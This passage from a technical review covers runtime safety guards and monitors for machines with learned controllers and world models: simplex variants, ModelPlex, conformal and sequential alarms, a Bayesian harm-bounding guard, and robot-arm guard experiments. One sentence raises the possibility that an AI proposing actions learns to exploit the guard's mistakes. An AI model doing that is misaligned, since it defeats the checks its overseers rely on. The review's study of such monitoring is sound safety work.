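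3. The decision module simulates the plan from the current state. If every future state is safe, it stores the plan in place of the old one. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, it keeps the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command in the stored plan. The module then deletes that command, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the block on a dry road, and the plan is to carry on for 0.1 seconds and then brake. The simulated car stops 33 metres short, so the module stores the plan and the car drives on. The checks every 2 metres after that also pass, down to 28 metres, where the simulated car stops 1 metre short. At 26 metres, the simulated car hits the block, so the module rejects the new plan and brakes, as the plan stored at 28 metres requires. The car stops 1 metre from the block.

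The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a plan that is safe forever. At each later step, the module either accepts a new plan that it has just checked for safety or keeps the old one. The rest of the old plan is still safe because the whole plan was safe one step earlier under any disturbance the model allows. So the machine always has a safe plan for the state it is actually in. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the primary system or the backup.

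A module could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, but an aircraft that started out flying in circles would then circle forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary system stays in control throughout if it issues only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

They first tested the design on simulated robots that start in a circle and cross to the opposite side. With seven robots, the backup at one point proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module fell back on stored plans 10 times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

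The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from all sides. The primary system flew each aircraft straight across, so they would have collided in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft, so larger groups were a hard test. The module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

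| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but sent them on long detours, whereas black-box simplex intervened only as much as necessary. With fifteen, the aircraft began flying in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

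These results show that a system with two unreliable controllers can be safe if the module can predict what their commands will do, but they don't cover cases where its predictions are wrong. In the simulation, the same flight model checked the plans and moved the aircraft, which is how fifteen of them could pass with six inches to spare. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but don't consider this "overly burdensome", because traditional control theory needs one too.

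The method can cover errors up to a stated size. In a further robot test, the module allowed for small disturbances to every position and velocity at each step. It calculated the whole region each robot might reach, rather than a single future path, in about 2 milliseconds. The regions grow as the module predicts further ahead, so it has to reject more plans. For the car, allowing for any braking rate between 4 and 8 metres per second squared would bring back the 52-metre switch. If the model allows only for 8, the car hits the block on the wet road with black-box simplex, as it does with ordinary simplex.

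Other researchers are developing different kinds of proof that are carried out while the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for learned certificates, which are functions meant to show that a controller is safe. Its method verifies a certificate only for the states just ahead.

### ModelPlex: checking whether the proof still applies

Black-box simplex uses its model to predict the future but does not check whether past predictions came true. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, adds this check. It starts with a safety proof about a model and derives the conditions that measurements must meet for the proof to apply to the real machine.

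Engineers write a model that combines the controller's permitted choices with the equations of motion. They then prove that every run of the model is safe. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out accidents and remains true after every step of the model. For the car, the invariant is that the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance.

ModelPlex then checks whether some run of the model could lead from each measurement to the next. If so, the invariant still holds and the car is still safe. Checking this directly would require solving equations of motion while the car is moving, so ModelPlex uses a further proof to convert the check into a formula in ordinary arithmetic. The onboard computer only has to insert the latest readings.

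The method in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) also allows for imperfect brakes and sensors. If the model permits a certain amount of wheel slip, the monitor checks whether any slip within that limit could explain the measured motion. It treats sensor error the same way, checking whether any possible true values fit both the readings and the model.

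This tolerance can hide a real error. Suppose the speedometer is accurate to within 0.3 metres per second and the car brakes on the wet road. The model predicts that the speed will fall by 0.8 metres per second in each 0.1-second step, but it falls by only 0.4. Each reading could be off by 0.3, so a monitor that compares only successive readings accepts any discrepancy up to 0.6. It would never raise an alarm, even though the car is braking at half the expected rate.

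Mitsch and Platzer handle such drift by tracking the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. After two steps, the car's speed is 0.8 metres per second higher than predicted, which sensor error can no longer explain, so the monitor raises an alarm. In simulations with perfect sensors, their monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps that raised no alarm in a water tank model fit the model.

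They also prove two theorems about what a fallback can do after an alarm. The first covers a bad command, such as an instruction to accelerate when the verified controller would have braked. The monitor can catch the command before it reaches the engine and replace it with a safe one. The invariant then still holds after the next step, provided the car moves as the model predicts.

The second theorem covers a mismatch between the model and the measured motion, and it is much weaker in practice. It guarantees safety if the fallback acts from the last state that fitted the model and the car then moves as the model predicts. But the monitor detects the mismatch only from its effects, and by then the car has left that state. On the wet road, the alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the car starts braking, when the car is about 23 metres from the block and needs another 46 metres to stop. ModelPlex correctly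 detects that the safety proof no longer applies, but the backup cannot prevent the collision.

### Planning for a failure of perception

ModelPlex assumes that every sensor stays within its stated error. Learned perception can't guarantee this, because a neural network's estimate can be wrong by any amount when an image is out of distribution. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone designed a controller for this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023).

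Sinha and colleagues' method is a form of model-predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their controller makes two plans each time, both starting with the same command. The normal plan is for completing the task and uses position estimates from the camera. The fallback plan uses only sensors that will still work if perception fails, such as speed sensors, and must end in a recovery region, where a simple policy can keep the machine safe without perception. For a delivery drone, this region might be the ground in an open field.

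The controller may issue a command only if both plans exist. If an alarm signals that perception has failed, the machine follows the fallback plan from the previous step, which it made while its position estimate was still good. As in black-box simplex, a safe plan is ready before anything goes wrong.

The safety theorem requires the perception error to stay within a chosen tolerance until the alarm sounds, after which the error can be any size. The theorem also assumes that the equations of motion are correct, disturbances such as wind stay within a known limit, and the fallback sensors are always accurate.

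Two simulated drone tests show why the controller has to plan ahead for failure. In the first, a drone lost its vision while landing. An ordinary controller that trusted the position estimates crashed, but the new one broke off the landing and flew upwards. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it must never land. The new controller kept a landing spot on the near side within reach and slowed down until it found a safe path to the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing spot only after its vision failed, and it landed on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the new controller a perfect alarm in both tests.

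A third test used a realistic alarm. A simulated aircraft taxied along a runway, using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a halt. Without it, the aircraft left the runway in all 20 trials in which rain began 20 seconds into the run. Sinha and colleagues used a statistical method to set the alarm's threshold from 100 runs, then tested it on 900 more. With the threshold set to keep the risk of failure to at most 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

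Sinha and colleagues' controller relies on the learned part until the alarm sounds, whereas designers of safety filters usually assume that the learned part could fail at any moment. This gives the aircraft more freedom, but it makes the safety argument depend on the alarm.

### Which model errors the proofs cover

The four approaches make different assumptions, and each one's assumptions determine the errors it can handle.

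| Method | Physical model | Sensors | Timing | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The recoverable set is correct for the backup | Readings are accurate, or the set includes a margin for their error | The decision module and backup run on schedule | Any bad command, and physical errors within the margin |
| Black-box simplex | The simulation includes everything the machine might do | Error stays within a stated limit | The next stored command is always ready; a late check does no harm | Any bad command or backup plan, and physical errors within the limit |
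| ModelPlex | The machine follows the model once the fallback acts | Error stays within a stated limit | The fallback replaces a bad command before it takes effect | Bad commands; it can detect larger physical errors, but doesn't guarantee recovery |
| Fallback-safe control | The equations are right and disturbances stay within a limit | Perception may fail completely, but the fallback sensors may not | The alarm sounds as soon as perception exceeds its tolerance | Perception errors of any size after the alarm, and physical errors within the limit |

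All four give strong protection against a bad primary system, which simplex was designed to provide. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends simplex for systems with learned parts because nobody can anticipate all their behaviour before release. All four, however, protect much less consistently against a wrong world model.

Errors in the local model, such as a missed pedestrian, are the hardest to cover in general. Fallback-safe control comes closest, but it was tested on machines that lost track of their own position in known surroundings. The designers had told the drone where the road was, and its fallback plan would not have accounted for a person standing at the landing spot. The car that mistakes a concrete block for a cardboard box has the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by applying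 simplex to perception instead of control, so that a learned component and a safety component can exchange information about the surroundings.

The proofs cover errors in the domain model, such as a wrong braking rate, up to the limit the designers chose. If that limit is wide enough for ice, the car must drive slowly even on dry roads, as described earlier.

The other option is to detect the slippery road in time. If the car on the wet road braked hard for 0.2 seconds with 60 metres left, the ModelPlex monitor would raise its alarm at 56 metres, and the car would need only 46 to stop. Gentle braking would not reveal the problem, because the car can slow at 2 metres per second squared on a wet road as well as on a dry one, so the readings would match the model. A car that never brakes hard in normal driving could therefore pass every check for months with the wrong braking rate in its model.

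## What statistics can show about a model that no longer fits

ModelPlex compares measurements with limits that engineers derived from a proof. A learned world model has no such limits, because nobody knows in advance how large its errors should be. Designers have to estimate what is normal from past errors. Statistical theory gives them good control over false alarms, but much weaker guarantees about how quickly a monitor will catch a real fault.

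### Prediction error as a signal

A world model predicts the next sensor readings, and the prediction error is the difference between those predictions and the actual readings. On the wet road, the model predicted that the car's speed would fall by 0.8 metres per second in each step, but it fell by only 0.4, so the error was 0.4 metres per second. Models that work from camera images first compress each image into a list of numbers. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the distance between the list a robot's model predicted and the list it computes from the next image.

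Some error is normal because sensors are noisy and roads are uneven, so a monitor needs a rule for when an error is too large, or when errors have been slightly too large for too long. Even a good rule does not measure danger directly. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. For example, a model could predict every building and parked car correctly and still miss a pedestrian.

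### Setting a threshold from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold. Suppose engineers record 99 prediction errors while the model is working well, sort them by size, and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next error arises in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among them, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the threshold. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the general formula: with *n* past errors and a target false-alarm rate of α, this chance is *n*(1 − α), rounded up, divided by *n* + 1.

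A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a car, because a monitor that checks ten readings a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers need at least 999 past errors to lower the rate to 1 in 1,000, and even then the monitor will raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher in towns than on motorways. It covers only false alarms, so if the road turns icy, conformal prediction does not estimate how many of the new errors will cross the threshold.

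The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Errors from a single drive are rarely exchangeable. Ten readings from the same second share the same road, tyres and weather, and if it starts to rain halfway through the drive, the later errors differ from the earlier ones. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, instead give each whole run one score, so that only the runs have to be exchangeable. That assumption is easier to defend, but the engineers need 99 past drives instead of 99 past readings.

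Even whole runs may not be exchangeable. Cao and Bansal point out that a guard changes the data when it intervenes, because the new runs contain recovery manoeuvres that the old ones may lack. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises a related doubt about models that keep learning during use, because the model being tested then produces the scores used to test it.

How much this matters depends on how the threshold is used. An alarm tests the assumption of exchangeability. If ice makes the new errors unlike the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds, but the designers want the alarm to go off then anyway. A planner might use the threshold as a safety margin, keeping the car that much further from obstacles because the model is rarely wrong by more than that. The margin then becomes unreliable on ice, when the car needs it.

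### Letting the threshold adapt

Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption by letting the threshold move. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, raises the threshold after each error that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after each error that does not. It does so by adjusting the rate α used to pick the threshold:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a non-miss raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets nine non-misses.

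The share of misses over *T* readings then differs from 10% by at most 181/*T*, whatever happens in the world. The difference is therefore at most one percentage point after about 18,100 readings, or half an hour at ten readings a second. In tests on share prices, a fixed threshold failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target.

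The proof needs no assumptions about the world because, if misses keep accumulating, α falls below zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so no error can exceed it. But a car that used this threshold as its safety margin would then be unable to drive.

The guarantee also holds only on average over time, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual guarantee. A ten per cent error rate allows six minutes of errors in an hour's drive, and all six could fall on the icy stretch.

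An adaptive threshold is also not much use as an alarm, because it soon rises to cover the errors on ice. The useful signal is the threshold's size. In Cao and Bansal's design, the guard checks the proposed action against every state within the current threshold of the prediction and judges it by the worst result, so the guard becomes more cautious as the model's recent errors grow.

### Adding up the evidence

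A threshold on single readings easily misses a small, lasting change that makes every error slightly larger but none large enough to stand out. A sequential test can detect such a change because it accumulates evidence across readings.

Statisticians explain these tests through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each reading, bets that the error will look like one a wrong model would make. If the model is right, the odds are fair and the gambler's expected capital stays at one. A process with this property is a martingale.

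Suppose the gambler can't go into debt and stops on reaching 1,000. The expected capital is still at most one, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. This is Ville's inequality. If a monitor raises its alarm at 1,000, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long it runs. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses a threshold of 100, which limits that chance to 1%, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) applies the same rule in software that monitors streams of data.

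If the designers know how errors are distributed under both the right model and the wrong one, the best bet multiplies the capital after each reading by the probability of the observed error under the wrong model, divided by its probability under the right one.

They usually know neither distribution, but they can still bet on the rank of each new error. While the errors are exchangeable, a new error is equally likely to take any rank among those so far. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the new error is the largest yet, by 0.5 if it is the smallest, and by something in between otherwise. These factors average one, so the bet is fair. If the capital starts at one unit, about 18 record-high errors in a row would bring it to the alarm threshold of 1,000.

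A test of this kind detects changes in the errors, so it can miss a model that was wrong from the start. If the road was already wet when the drive began, the errors may be large from the first reading and stay that way, and the ranks will look normal. To catch this, the monitor has to compare the errors with a record from earlier drives on which the model was right.

### How long detection takes

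There is a limit to how fast any test can be. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, the average number of readings before a true alarm is at least

ln(1/α) / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average reading provides that the model is wrong, when it is wrong. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one, it is half the square of the shift in the average error. With α at 1 in 1,000, the numerator is 6.9. The table converts the result to seconds at ten readings a second, and to distance for a car at 72 km/h.

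| Shift in the average error | KL | Readings | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | About 55 | 5.5 seconds | 110 metres |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | About 14 | 1.4 seconds | 28 metres |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | About 4 | 0.4 seconds | 8 metres |

A car 60 metres from a concrete block has time to detect the largest of these shifts, but it would hit the block long before detecting the smallest. Halving the shift quadruples the detection delay. Making the limit on false alarms a thousand times stricter, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, only doubles the delay.

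These are best cases because they assume that the designers know the size of the shift, that the readings are independent, and that the test starts at the moment the model goes wrong. The last assumption matters because, in the betting game on ranks, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% per reading while the model is right. After an hour, the capital is so small that the alarm would take nearly seven minutes to sound, even if every later error were larger than all those before it.

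*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard test's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to how long the test ran before the change. Its new test starts a new bet at every reading and combines them all, so that recent bets don't carry old losses. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation, the new test detected a late change about 350 times faster than the standard test.

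They also cover another way of limiting false alarms, which suits a car that can recover from one. Designers can require a long average time before the first false alarm, instead of capping the chance of ever raising one. If that average is a year of continuous driving, at ten readings a second, the formula gives a detection delay of about 16 seconds for the half-deviation shift and about one second for the two-deviation shift. A false alarm can still come early despite a long average, so Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add a separate limit on how likely that is.

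### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of model errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when the model is right. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 occasions, then a million occasions include 100 errors, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are right.

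Better detection would hardly help, since catching all 100 errors would add only one true alarm. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be right. Laboratory results can make the monitor look better than it is, because on a test set in which half of the cases were errors, the original monitor would be right in 99% of its alarms.

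The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that the model is wrong from 0.01% to about 1%. The right response depends on how disruptive or risky that response is. Slowing down a little is probably worth it for a 1% chance. Pulling over every time would mean about a hundred needless stops for each useful one, and stopping beside a busy road is itself dangerous.

### Errors that leave no trace

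The methods so far work only when a wrong model produces unusual readings, and a car that only brakes gently on a slippery road doesn't produce any. In Agrawal and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence is then close to zero, which makes the minimum delay before detection extremely long. A better test can't fix this, because the readings contain almost no evidence that the model is wrong.

Research on tyres supports this. Available grip can be estimated only when a tyre slips noticeably against the road. *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a method that starts estimating only once there is enough sideways slip. In one test, the steering angle increased gradually, and the estimate stayed at its initial friction coefficient of 0.5 for the first 12 seconds. That value corresponds to braking at about 4.9 metres per second squared, while the true figure on the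 icy road in the earlier example was 2 metres per second squared.

Extrapolating from gentle driving can be dangerous too. In a simulation, *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) fitted a tyre model to data in which slip never exceeded 2%, and the model greatly overestimated the maximum grip. With data up to 8% slip, which included the true maximum, the model fitted well up to that point. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) reports accurate results from a simulation with aggressive driving, but predicts lower accuracy in natural driving because every method it compared depends on high slip.

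The car can get the missing evidence by testing the road. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a system that applies extra torque to the wheels to measure the available grip while still following the driver's steering and braking. This is the best way to detect a slippery surface under the car, but it can't detect a patch of ice 50 metres ahead.

A local model can also be wrong without the error showing up in its observations. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden behind something else. Its model predicts a clear path, and as long as the obstacle stays hidden, the camera shows nothing to contradict the prediction.

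### Early warnings and what they miss

Designers can measure prediction error only after the event, so they also look for signs that a model is about to be wrong. One approach is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The models should agree except where they had little data.

Disagreement between models can reveal an unfamiliar situation when they predict a single step, but this can fail over longer predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type of learned world model on four simulated control tasks. Each model predicted 50 steps ahead without new observations. When the starting point was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but soon fell to normal, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations common in the training data, so the models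 agreed with each other but were wrong about the real situation. Cao and Bansal report a similar failure for a simulated car on a slippery patch.

The other common approach is to detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. In one example, brightening a set of images cut a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

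To see how much a better detector could help, they simulated a perfect one, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each set. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, because the networks made those errors on familiar images. It missed more when the images were distorted or deliberately altered to mislead the network. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions.

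Real detectors are imperfect even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines popular methods that reuse a trained classifier. Some measure whether an image produces unusual internal features, and others measure whether the classifier's label is uncertain. Neither property shows whether the image came from a new source. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based method could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Larger models and combinations of models did not remove the problem.

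These results are a strong reason not to rely on such a detector alone, but it can still be useful. When an image shows a kind of object the network has no label for, the network's answer is bound to be wrong, and a detector that flags the image can give a warning before any harm. The concrete block is harder to catch. If it looks like an ordinary cardboard box on an ordinary road, the image is familiar and the network's confidence is high, so there is nothing to trigger either kind of detector.

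### Bounding harm across all plausible models

A guard could instead use several models from the start, rather than wait for one to prove wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out the theory of such a guard, building on the proposals for guaranteed safe AI. The guard keeps many candidate models, called theories, and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Before each action, it looks for the plausible theory that predicts the highest chance of harm. If that chance exceeds a set limit, the guard blocks the action.

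They compare this to a committee in which one member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. But if the committee acts only when its most worried member accepts the risk, the true risk can't be higher than the highest estimate on the committee.

Suppose the car assigns a probability of 90% to a dry road, 9% to a wet one and 1% to an icy one. At its present speed, the chance of a collision is 0.1% if the road is dry, 20% if it is wet and 90% if it is icy. The worst-case chance of a collision is 90%, while the weighted average is about 3%, which might look acceptable.

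The result depends on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the fraction is 5%, the car keeps the dry and wet theories, and the bound is 20%. If it is 0.5%, the car also keeps the ice theory, and the bound is 90%.

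They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every step if the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's initial probability. If the designers initially gave ice a 1% chance and want 95% confidence, the cutoff must be below 0.05%. So the more surprising the truth, the longer the list has to be. The proof does not require exchangeable data.

This approach can handle an error that does not show up in the data. During gentle driving, the dry-road and icy-road theories predict the same readings, so the data do not change their relative probabilities. Ice remains a possibility, and the car drives cautiously until it has braked hard enough to rule ice out. A monitor that reacts only to unusual readings would have let the car continue at full speed.

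The guard may be too cautious, as in a small experiment by Bengio and colleagues. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. When the guard's cutoff for blocking a choice was very low, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With a high cutoff, explosions were frequent. With cutoffs in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

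Even with a guard that used the true theory, the agent often died when the guard allowed a 10% risk of death per action. Over 25 actions, that gives a 93% chance of death. The limit for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the risk people would accept for a whole journey.

Exact Bayesian calculations like this one are too large to carry out for a realistic world model, and the guard would also have to find the most worrying plausible theory before every action. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate both steps, but such a network could be wrong, and an AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how the system would get reliable data about harm.

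The bound also depends on the true theory being among the candidates. If it is missing, the probabilities at best concentrate on the theories that predict the data most closely, and those may be wrong about harm. For example, if a car has only theories in which the brown object is a cardboard box, even the most cautious theory will permit driving on.

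## Experiments with robots that use learned world models

Since nobody can compute the ideal cautious guard for a realistic world model, engineers build approximations and test them on robots. Robot arms suit this work because no one can write exact equations for a toppling stack of blocks, and a failure does little damage. In most of these trials, the arm's world model is learned from recorded runs, and a guard uses that same model's forecasts to decide whether to allow the next action, even though the model may be wrong.

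### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

UNISafe, the guard built by Seo and colleagues, works like a learned version of simplex. Engineers record runs and label the moments when something has gone wrong, such as a fallen block. A world model learns from these recordings to predict what each action will do and whether it will end in failure. A backup policy then trains on the model's predictions. This training also produces a safety score for every state, which estimates how close the robot would come to failure if the backup took over there. During operation, the guard predicts the state that the primary system's next action would lead to, and hands control to the backup if that state's score is too low.

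An earlier guard, LatentSafe, does only this. Seo and colleagues show its weakness with a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a certain dangerous area. When the model predicts a path into that area, the imagined car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere. A backup that practises in such a model learns that the area is harmless.

UNISafe therefore also treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks (five for the robot arm, ten for the car) each predict the model's next state, and the more they disagree, the less well the training data cover the action. The measure subtracts the random noise that each network predicts, so an action with a familiar but variable outcome doesn't count as unfamiliar. A conformal method sets a limit on the disagreement, and any step above it counts as a failure during the backup's training. The backup thus learns to avoid unfamiliar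 situations and the states that lead unavoidably to them.

In one test with the car, the training data held 1,000 runs that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting points where the car faced an obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe 63%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starting points, the two performed about equally well, at 97% and 98%. They also classified states equally well when the data included 1,000 random runs instead of 50. UNISafe's extra caution is therefore useful mainly where data about failures are scarce, as they usually are for serious accidents.

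In the main simulated test, which was harder, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tried two primary systems, one trained by trial and error and one trained to imitate successful runs.

| Primary system | Guard | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
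| Trial and error | LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trial and error | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Imitation | LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the first primary system's failures across 1,000 random starts and overrode more than a third of all actions. With the second system, UNISafe cut failures by 29 percentage points but raised successes by only 5, because many more runs ended unfinished. The second system did worse with LatentSafe than with no guard. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction, the first system failed in 52% of runs without a guard, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe.

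The failure rate is a poor measure on its own, as a variant of UNISafe shows. This variant used the disagreement between the networks without separating out noise. It had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, at 18%, slightly better than the full method. But 28% of its runs timed out, and its success rate was 54%, lower than with no guard.

Seo and colleagues then tested a real Franka arm on Jenga, where it has to take a block from a tower and place it on top. They trained the world model on 720 runs, including 90 failures. For the test, they took 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed and replayed the same commands through each guard. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more often, overriding 19% of the commands compared with 8% for LatentSafe.

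That is a large difference, and the test used real blocks. But all 50 recordings were of failures, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would disrupt a run that was going well. A replay also differs from live control because the recorded commands don't adjust to what the guard has just done.

If even the backup's action would have too uncertain a result, UNISafe halts the arm and calls for a person. In demonstrations, the arm did not halt when the target block was a new colour, but it did when the scene changed much more. Seo and colleagues kept the tower's layout fixed throughout. They say the model can't reliably protect a tower with an entirely different layout, though it can still detect that the layout is unfamiliar.

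### Reacting to errors already observed

UNISafe relies on its networks making different predictions wherever the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal built a case where this fails, in which a simulated car crossed a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as it did in any of its 1,500 training runs. The networks had all learned the same ordinary speed, so their predictions matched inside the patch as well as outside it. UNISafe therefore did not intervene, and the car hit an obstacle.

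Cao and Bansal's guard becomes more cautious as recent prediction errors grow. Those errors jumped when the car entered the patch, so the guard steered it away in time. Another rival, ACoFi, becomes more cautious when its own safety scores contradict each other. It crashed too, because those scores, learned inside the wrong model, were consistent with one another.

Cao and Bansal cap the guard's adaptive threshold, which could otherwise grow without limit, at a level set from earlier runs. The threshold starts at the cap, when the guard has little data, and falls as the guard's predictions prove accurate. The drawback is that prediction errors larger than the cap don't make the guard any more cautious.

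In their second simulation, an arm had to lift a globe onto a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. Under ordinary conditions, the new guard had the fewest failures. Cao and Bansal then created a mismatch between the model and the robot, either by changing the time each prediction covered or by giving the model camera images up to four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but its networks disagreed so frequently that the backup kept taking over, and the arm often stalled without finishing. The new guard had the highest success rate, though it left more runs unfinished than it had under ordinary conditions. Cao and Bansal attribute this to a primary system that had never learned to resume after an interruption.

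In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 failures and 20 successes in each of three conditions: ordinary operation, sudden jerks of the dustpan, and delayed images, where the model received images ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old. They replayed all 120 recordings under four guards, making 480 runs. Replaying successes as well as failures improves on the Jenga test because it can reveal a guard that spoils good runs. In ordinary operation, every guard prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new guard both did well. With delayed images, the best of the other guards prevented half as many failures as the new guard. Cao and Bansal suspect that the old images still looked familiar, so UNISafe's networks disagreed little.

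The two guards get their evidence at different times. UNISafe evaluates an action before the robot tries it, so it can block the first action that would lead to an unfamiliar situation. It fails when all its networks have learned the same mistake. Cao and Bansal's guard doesn't have this weakness, but it works only if something goes measurably wrong early enough for the backup to respond. The car had enough time on the slippery patch, but a robot would not if a tower collapsed at the first bad push. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

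A guard could use both signals. Each would cover a gap in the other, but the guard would probably also make the needless interventions that each signal causes. Even observed errors would not reveal a concrete block that looks like a cardboard box, because Cao and Bansal's guard compares each prediction with the model's own reading of the camera image.

### Rescued runs and broken ones

A guard that takes control can also cause a failure. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their primary system was π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that works from camera images and a written instruction. They gave it ten tasks at a simulated kitchen table, such as opening the middle drawer or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Its success rate is normally 98%, so they shifted the arm's starting pose and most of the objects until the rate fell to 72.6%.

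Their guard is meant to get the task finished, whereas the others are meant to prevent accidents. A monitor learns from 200 runs of each task to estimate how close the primary system is to finishing. If progress stalls, a planner tests many short sequences of actions in a learned world model and picks the one that the monitor rates best. The arm carries out the first few steps, then the primary system takes over again.

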